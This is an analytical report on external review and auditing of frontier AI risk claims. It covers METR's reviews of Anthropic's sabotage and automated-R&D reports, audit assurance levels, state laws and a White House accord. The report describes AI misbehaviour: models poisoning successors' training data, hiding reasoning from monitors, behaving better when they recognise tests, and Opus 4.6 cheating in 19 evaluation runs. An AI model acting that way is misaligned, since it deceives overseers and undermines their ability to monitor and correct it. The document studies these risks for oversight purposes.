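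Judgments of this kind also affect steps that look purely factual. Someone had to decide how many deaths make a harm severe enough to include in the threat model. The usual 95% confidence level is also a choice. A reader who wanted 99% confidence that the miss rate was below 1% would ask for 459 clean attempts instead of 299. An auditor can check the arithmetic at either level but can't prove which level is right.

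One could object that these checks leave out the most important question, which is whether the developer's risk limit is acceptable. A developer could set its limit at 0.2 catastrophes a year, prove to an auditor that the true figure is 0.1, and pass.

Verification can't catch a bad criterion, as the objection says, but once an auditor has confirmed the figure of 0.1, everyone else can apply their own limit to it. A regulator whose limit is 0.02 knows that the model exceeds it, whatever the developer has concluded. Without the audit, the developer could dispute the figure, and the two might never discuss how much risk is acceptable. Outsiders can also check whether the developer is consistent. If it held its previous model to a limit of 0.02 and this one to 0.2, it has to explain why people should now bear ten times the risk.

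Outsiders who can see that a criterion is too lax may still be unable to change it. An aircraft manufacturer has to meet its regulator's limit, but the biology developer chooses its own limit and also judges whether its model stays within it. Better evidence would help outsiders check that judgment, but the company would still choose the limit unless someone else had the authority to set it.

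## What METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments found

METR saw unredacted text and internal evidence for its three reviews of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk, unlike the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case. Each time, it agreed that the risk was as low as Anthropic claimed, but in the third review it found that Anthropic's report didn't contain enough evidence to show this.

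METR answered much the same questions in each review, although the third report had no redactions for it to judge:

| About the argument | About the redactions |
|---|---|
| Does the report contain enough information to assess the risk? | What kind of material is missing, and how much? |
| How strong are the reasoning and analysis? | Are the developer's stated reasons for removing it convincing? |
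| Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim, and why? | Do the redactions fairly balance the developer's interests against the public's? |
| What would reduce the risk further? | Do they affect any of the reviewer's disagreements? |

METR calls an issue "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain. A "critical" issue would lead METR to reject the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

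### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in the summer of 2025 and described it as practice for duties that its policy might later impose. The report covered sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or poisoning the data used to train its successors. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. Its reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

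For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and sample data from its alignment assessment. That assessment looks for signs that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's review and asked the company to confirm each one.

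One item on the checklist led to a correction. METR asked whether training had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If training punishes a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and people who monitor its reasoning will miss it. Anthropic first answered that this had happened only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

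METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It conducted only one interview before finishing the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about reasoning that a model never writes down. METR thought Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal "instinctively", or recognise that it was being tested without mentioning it, and that Anthropic's tests could miss both. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it thought Opus 4's abilities were so limited that this was unlikely to create a significant risk.

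METR found the redactions justified and accurately marked. The redactions that mattered most to its assessment concerned how much Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and from Opus 4.1. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a public note that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing behind Opus 4, adjusted for better algorithms. METR couldn't verify the estimate directly. Over several drafts, the issues METR listed fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new.

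### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

METR's second review covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* again called the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that the alignment assessment had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. It also argued that ambitious harm would be very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring because the model had limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans.

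On 11 February 2026, METR received the report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the overall rating but makes two major objections.

One concern is that Opus 4.6 may recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than it otherwise would. METR already had examples of bad behaviour that made it doubt how much the assessment could detect. While measuring the models' abilities, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way.

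METR also found that Anthropic gave little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't trust to catch dangerous new abilities. METR wanted testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

Private correspondence sometimes made METR less confident in Anthropic's published results. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

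METR thought that revealing any of the five redacted passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic, and that the public would learn little about the risk from it. It also thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside, and that the label on another should include operational security as well as public safety.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March that resolved two significant and six minor issues. In the updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals. It also still wanted Anthropic to state an assumption from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The assumption matters because Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6.

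METR (2026) published both versions of its review on 12 March and recommended the earlier one, which assesses the report as METR first received it. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 staff

METR's third review, published in May, covered the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Models that can do research on their own might speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between countries. If they also had dangerous goals, they might cause a catastrophe themselves. Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe this way as "very low".

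Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and so can't fully automate AI research. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model that can't automate AI research probably can't automate weapons research either. It concluded that the risk was very low.

The whole argument depends on the first claim, but Anthropic's usual tests could no longer support it because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them for the results to be informative. The company relied mainly on the survey METR had criticised in March. For that survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

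Eleven employees answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the latter five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

But one of the five never answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer, rather than a unanimous result. The missing answer came from someone whose first response had suggested a higher risk.

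The larger problem is that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought it met the threshold.

METR also thought the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees learned from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's older policy that called for stronger protections. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than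 on a form. METR had seen only summaries of those conversations, and saw no sign in them that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

Because of its earlier experiments on software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. Employees who had spent little time with a new model would find it especially hard to guess what the model could do with better tools.

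METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting employees enter any percentage. It also wanted more participants, neutral wording, and details of how long each had used the model. Better evidence could include measures that might give early signs of AI research speeding up, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### Gaps that a better survey wouldn't fix

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. One was Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it explicitly. Anthropic could, for example, have compared the model's performance with that of human experts in several fields.

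Anthropic also considered only full automation. METR disagreed that ruling this out was enough to rule out the danger, because AI progress could speed up enormously if a model did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, even if people still chose what to study.

METR's ratings of the main claims, after the changes it expected Anthropic to make, show where the argument fails:

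| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

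METR accepts Anthropic's premise and its conclusion, but isn't sure that the conclusion follows from the premise.

Anthropic asked METR to comment on redactions in its sabotage reports, but this section had none because Anthropic had summarised much of its evidence instead of including it. METR saw the survey questions, an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. METR found the public summaries generally consistent with this material, but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published more of it.

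METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements, so it removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. These changes did not address the larger problems, and METR still judged the evidence inadequate.

### Why a correct rating wasn't enough

METR agreed with the "very low" rating because of evidence that wasn't in the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. With only the report as evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

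The purpose of a published justification is to let readers judge a claim before they know how things will turn out. Someone who read the report in February had no good reason to believe the risk was "very low" instead of, say, "probably low, but we aren't sure". The weak survey was therefore a problem even if Anthropic turned out to be right, because METR's agreement in May doesn't improve the February evidence.

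The same method could give the same result for a dangerous model. If employees gave the next model a 40% chance of replacing their junior colleagues, they could again unanimously answer "unlikely". A correct rating for Opus 4.6 is therefore little reason to trust the method for the next model.

Evidence from months of public use also can't justify the original release, because people bear the risk before that evidence exists. If only the company's staff use a model, outsiders may never get such evidence.

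Anthropic might still have had good reasons it didn't publish. It gave METR examples of the model's mistakes, scores on an index of general capability, and an analysis of how employees used the model. METR found this material meaningful but needed evidence from outside the company to call the risk very low. Anthropic's staff worked with the model every day and may have known more than they could easily document. If so, their decision could have been sound, but the company didn't give readers enough reason to accept it.

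A reader who checks only METR's severity ratings could miss this failure. METR rates an issue critical only if it leads METR to reject the report's conclusion, so a badly supported report can have no critical issues if strong outside evidence supports its conclusion. METR acknowledges that without such evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical.

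### Anthropic's rules for outside reviews

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aims to have outsiders regularly conduct public reviews of its Risk Reports. It calls this an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for such reviews. The current version of the policy requires a review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automating AI research.

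A report is significantly redacted if its redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important and, as a result, readers of the public version can't meaningfully assess whether they agree. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

The Trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report. A revision on 29 April introduced this power and the Trust's role in approving reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

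Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities and understand how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so a group that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies shouldn't qualify. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. Those people also can't be related to, in a relationship with, or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the Board, but the Trust must approve them.

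At least one reviewer must see each section of the report, redacted only where the law prohibits disclosure or Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions. Reviewers address four questions about the argument and four about the redactions, all of which METR had already used. Anthropic asks them to report their findings publicly. It may stop them from revealing confidential information, but not from criticising its argument or conduct.

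### What the mandatory trigger would miss

Because both conditions must hold, the requirement leaves out some of the reports that most need an outside review.

| Situation | Is a review mandatory? |
|---|---|
| A model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, and the public report removes key evidence | Yes |
| The same model, but with only minor redactions | No |
| A model falls just short of doubling the pace of AI progress, and the report is heavily redacted | No |
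| A model crosses only the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, and the report is heavily redacted | No |
| A model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, but the report summarises key evidence instead of redacting it | Apparently not |

Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because any expert can review a lightly redacted report without a formal process, and few organisations can do formal reviews. Leaving out a model that crosses only the weapons threshold is harder to defend, since its report may have the strongest safety reasons for heavy redactions.

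The automated-research section also shows that a report with no redactions can omit important evidence. The public report included neither the survey's exact wording nor the missing answer, and METR learned of both from Anthropic. Because the policy counts only redactions, a company can avoid the requirement more easily by leaving evidence out of the report than by including it and redacting it.

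The policy is also slightly inconsistent. Its table of planned safeguards includes outside review for models past the automated-research threshold but does not mention redactions. According to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

The Trust could fill all of these gaps by requesting a review. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report didn't trigger a mandatory review, because the company said its research was not yet twice as fast. The Next Web and thezvi both reported that the Trust could have requested a review of the report but had not. The next Risk Report isn't due until at least mid-November, so the August report is the latest one the Trust could send to reviewers. If the Trust has since asked for a private review of it, outsiders may not know.

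thezvi would have the Trust request a review next time at the latest. The Next Web puts outside review first on its list of things that would settle its questions about the August report, followed by an incident that Anthropic had redacted. A reviewer under the policy's rules would normally see the incident and could state whether it changed the level of risk, without revealing what had happened.

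### Limits of METR's reviews

METR's reviews depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. After the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game the review. METR can't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so outsiders can't compare them with what they later learn about the models.

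In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. It didn't, and the only change METR reports making because of the publication checks was to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6. METR could tell people throughout that it was conducting a review, so failing to publish one would have looked suspicious. But a possible veto could still make a reviewer more cautious. METR wants future publication checks to cover only redactions, and the policy's rules would not allow a general veto in a full review.

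All three reviews came after Anthropic had released the models. By the time METR finished its third review, in late April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually finish before the Board and Trust consider the report, but even then a review might finish after the model's release. METR's findings could improve the next report, but they came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6.

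Anthropic also chose the threats and wrote the arguments that METR assessed. METR didn't review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, a field in which it says it lacks expertise. Anthropic later raised a risk rating in one of those sections after finding a gap in its misuse classifiers. Someone reviewing only the automated-research section would have had no reason to look for that gap.

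METR thinks outside organisations should also carry out their own risk assessments, with threat models that may differ from the developer's. It tried this in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR set the question itself, so it was not limited to reviewing the argument a developer had chosen to make, but it still needed all four companies to take part.

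## What auditors would need: access, independence and a standard

METR could read Anthropic's unredacted reports and question its staff, but it reviewed arguments that Anthropic had chosen to make. An auditor would examine the company itself, including the parts that the arguments don't cover.

In the case of the hypothetical biology model, a tester finds out what the model does, for example by giving it laboratory problems and trying to get past its filter. A reviewer reads the developer's argument and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An auditor checks the developer's claims and practices against a standard. Here, the auditor would find out whether the filter runs on every customer's requests, whether the version on sale is the one the testers saw, and whether staff use another version with no filter.

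### A proposal for auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes in detail how such audits could work. Miles Brundage of the institute AVERI led the project. His many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already do testing and could be hired for audits, so some co-authors have a stake in the demand for audits.

In the paper, "verification" means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and "evaluation" means measuring the properties of a system or a company. A frontier AI audit does both. It relies on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and covers developers whose systems are at most a year behind the best. The risks it covers are misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence.

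The main argument for auditing companies instead of models is that a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. An auditor might approve the biology developer's main product and never see a riskier version the developer built for a partner. The finding might go out of date when an engineer loosens the filter. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat might carry them out as an agent with tools. Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filter.

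Since audits vary in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, practices that differ from the paperwork, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
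| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of logs, incident records, safety cases, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any system, process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
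| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that nobody is deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its conclusions should hold even if a well-funded company tries hard to cheat. The paper suggests that governments might one day need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

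*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and counts METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first examples. It says that some other fields wouldn't call work at this level an audit. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic still seem closer to AAL-1, because they covered selected arguments and depended heavily on the company's answers. With large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though the paper calls both dates uncertain.

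Cost is unlikely to hold the leading companies back, even if the paper's very uncertain estimates are much too low.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose the biology developer claims, "Our safeguards make the remaining biological risk acceptable." Its limit is again 0.02 expected catastrophes a year, which it meets if its safeguards miss no more than 2% of dangerous attempts.

Refuting a claim about safeguards often takes much less access than confirming it. At AAL-1, for example, a small team could switch the filter off to see what the model can do, then switch it on and attack it for three weeks. If every attack failed, the team could report that it had found no reliable way past the filter, but it would have only the developer's word that the filter covers every customer. If an attack succeeded repeatedly, the team could show that the developer's claim was doubtful without any further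 access.

An AAL-2 audit could also support a conclusion about the developer's conduct. The auditors could repeat some of the developer's tests, confirm that the tested model matches the one on sale, and look through sampled logs for requests that skipped the filter. They could interview staff and read the decision records to find out whether executives saw the miss rate before approving the release. They might still overlook an exempt customer whose traffic wasn't in the sample.

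With AAL-3 access, the auditors would see all of the developer's models, including an unfiltered one that only its researchers use. They could also track the miss rate over time. Their approval would lapse if the developer changed the filter or if a new way to bypass it spread. An AAL-4 audit could reach the same conclusion without assuming the developer is honest. It would be designed to catch a developer that secretly ran an unfiltered copy for a favoured client.

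The levels measure how sure an auditor can be, which is separate from how demanding the standard is, so no level would show that a rate of 0.02 catastrophes a year is low enough.

### Access

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about auditors. An auditor who can examine a model's weights could leak them, and one who works for several companies could pass one company's ideas to another. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict what some auditors can see.

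Other industries protect confidential information without keeping auditors out. A company considering buying another may send a "clean team" to read confidential files in a closed-off environment. Team members then stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar arrangements, along with having auditors work on the developer's premises, splitting sensitive subjects between them, and penalizing leaks. Secure computing environments could let auditors test a model without revealing their questions to the developer or being able to copy the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

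The paper also says that another auditor should be able to reproduce an audit from its records. These protections make that difficult if the first auditor had to leave all notes behind. The developer could address this by storing the notes securely and letting an oversight body read them.

Release schedules leave auditors little time. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. An auditor new to the company who started shortly before a release would either delay it or do a poor job.

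The proposed remedy is to check each thing as often as it changes. Auditors could examine a company's governance and security once or twice a year, review a new model when it is ready, and use software to check for changes to the filter every day. For the biology model, they would already know who approves exemptions and how the logs work, so they could spend the weeks before release on the model itself. This works only if the developer grants continuous access. If it refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors may do.

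### Independence

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Rules against paying more for a favourable result help, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings against auditors depending on a few large clients.

In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence. This rule would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few companies. If a specialist firm audited only six developers, did no other work and charged them equally, each would provide about 17% of the firm's income. The paper suggests that the limit may have to be higher, or that firms could also take on other work. But too much other work creates its own conflict, since a firm that sells advice to a developer may end up auditing its own suggestions.

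The better remedy is to stop developers from paying their auditors directly. The paper calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 it would require auditors to be paid from another source. For example, a public body could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors, so that developers could not use contracts to reward them.

Conflicts of interest are another problem, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, requiring others to disclose theirs, and normally imposing a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. Recent employees could still work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. This seems a reasonable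 compromise while the field is small, though an audit's outcome may depend on one of those questions.

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by doing the audits themselves. The paper argues that most would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, so it proposes private auditors under public supervision. The proposal is based on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. A similar body for AI could inspect audits, withdraw an auditor's accreditation and set standards that would need the government's final approval.

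### The missing standard

Even an independent auditor with full access needs a standard to audit against. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that no widely accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough to serve as one. Auditors could draw on regulations, international standards, good industry practice and the company's own promises, with experts filling the gaps. They should set their criteria before they see the results and be free to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the developer's.

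The company's own promises are the easiest of these sources to use and the least demanding. The auditor can confirm that the biology developer stayed within its limit of 0.02 without judging whether that limit is adequate. But if the developer promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what that means or accept the developer's interpretation.

Auditors could set a stricter limit themselves, but it isn't clear why a private firm should decide how much risk the public bears. In financial auditing, neither the company nor its auditor writes the accounting rules. For AI, a public body could similarly set the limit, and the auditor could check whether the developer meets it.

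Until someone sets that limit, an auditor could at least report separately on whether the developer met its own criterion and whether that criterion is adequate. For the second question, it could estimate how much risk remains and say whether other developers hold themselves to a stricter limit. Auditors who work with several companies would be well placed to make that comparison, if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

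Keeping the answers separate would also reduce what financial auditors call the expectations gap. The public tends to believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. With AI, people could easily take "audited" to mean "safe" when the auditor had only checked that the company followed its own rules.

### What an internal audit function could add

Many large organisations also have internal auditors, who work for the organisation but report to its board instead of the managers whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues examine how a frontier developer could set up internal audit. They see little evidence that outside checks currently cover developers' governance and internal controls, and point out that these checks mostly don't cover models used only by staff.

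Internal auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. Checks on the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Checks on decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer. At the biology developer, internal auditors might test the filter before each release and check once a year whether managers can overrule the safety team without telling the board.

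Internal auditors could also look at things an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. An employee with standing access to the logs is more likely than a visitor with a list of questions to notice that a filter skips some requests. The internal auditors' dated reports would give the outside auditor a record of what the board knew and when.

A company can employ its own auditors, use an outside firm, or have an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. In-house staff pose less of a security risk but may be less independent, and the mixed arrangement is a compromise. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that risk management is adequate, but they can choose how to do this.

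Internal audits don't replace outside ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers internal auditors too dependent on the company to give the public credible assurance. They can tell the board that a risk exceeds the company's limit, but if the board accepts the risk anyway, the public may never find out.

### Illinois's annual audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and large frontier developer. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

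The law requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit is annual, so a developer can release several models before an auditor looks at any of them.

The rules on independence are weaker. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose conflicts of interest. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act doesn't limit repeat business, require a waiting period for former employees or set up a body to accredit auditors.

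The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes AI audits more broadly, as involving judgments about catastrophic risk and how well safeguards work. Auditors may well need to make such judgments, but the Act does not require them to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

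But two provisions could bring the auditor close to that question. As in California, a developer must comply with its own framework and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to check whether the biology developer stayed within any limits set in its framework, and should report any public claim of "low" risk that the developer's internal tests contradict. A developer that openly describes a high risk and accepts it could still pass the audit.

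The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley writes that the state also receives the report, but under the enacted text the developer sends officials the redacted copy, and if they request access, the developer grants it "with redactions". The Illinois General Assembly may have expected officials to see more, since it exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. As the law is written, though, officials may see little more than the public does.

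A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Unfavorable audit findings aren't a violation by themselves, although the conduct they reveal may be. Developers could eventually follow a federal rule instead, but only if the audits it requires are at least roughly as strict.

### California's bills

Illinois's requirement resembles the audit clause that California dropped from SB 53. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow conduct rules. That would help keep auditors independent, but it wouldn't determine whether they judge compliance or acceptability. Another 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed in its early form that the state designate private bodies to certify developers against safety standards. Such a body would come closer to judging acceptability than an Illinois auditor,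 because it would need its own standard. The state would have to stop these bodies from competing for developers' business by offering lenient standards.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to host outside evaluators inside their companies. This could solve much of the timing problem. An evaluator who is already there when staff start using a new model doesn't have to wait for a system card, and can learn about a risky decision before the company makes it.

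Evaluators who work inside a company may still lack access. To reach anything like AAL-3, they would need the right to examine any system or decision, and to keep it for years. People who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, so rotating the evaluators would be a sensible precaution.

A company can promise to host evaluators without specifying what they should judge. They could check whether the company follows its framework. They could also say publicly that a model's remaining risk is too high, but only if their terms let them publish that opinion without the company's approval.

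### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page long and voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments: each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them too, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

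Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is narrower than what Illinois asks, because the company decides what it intends. If the biology developer designed its filter to stop 80% of dangerous requests and it does, the filter is operating as intended, even if 80% is far too low. The board committee could object to the design, but the auditor isn't asked to.

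The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to develop standards and best practices, and may eventually agree on some that an auditor can use, but they would be writing the standard for their own audits. The four commitments also don't mention publishing the auditor's findings.

Administration officials met company representatives on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The companies could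 therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply.

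## How judgments have been contested after release

Few of these audits have begun, so most challenges still come after the developer has made its decision. They come from watchdog groups, journalists, employees, officials and sometimes the developer itself. In three cases from 2026, readers can compare what a developer had published with what people learned later.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

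OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests.

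Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity can call for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. The misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). If so, OpenAI would have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation.

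OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had put this interpretation in the system card. It also said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

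An outside reading from 2025, before this model existed, partly supports both sides. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch understood the framework much as the Midas Project did. It listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity, but only for large-scale internal deployment, and signalled its uncertainty with "probably". On that reading, the requirement depends on how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model, which outsiders couldn't see.

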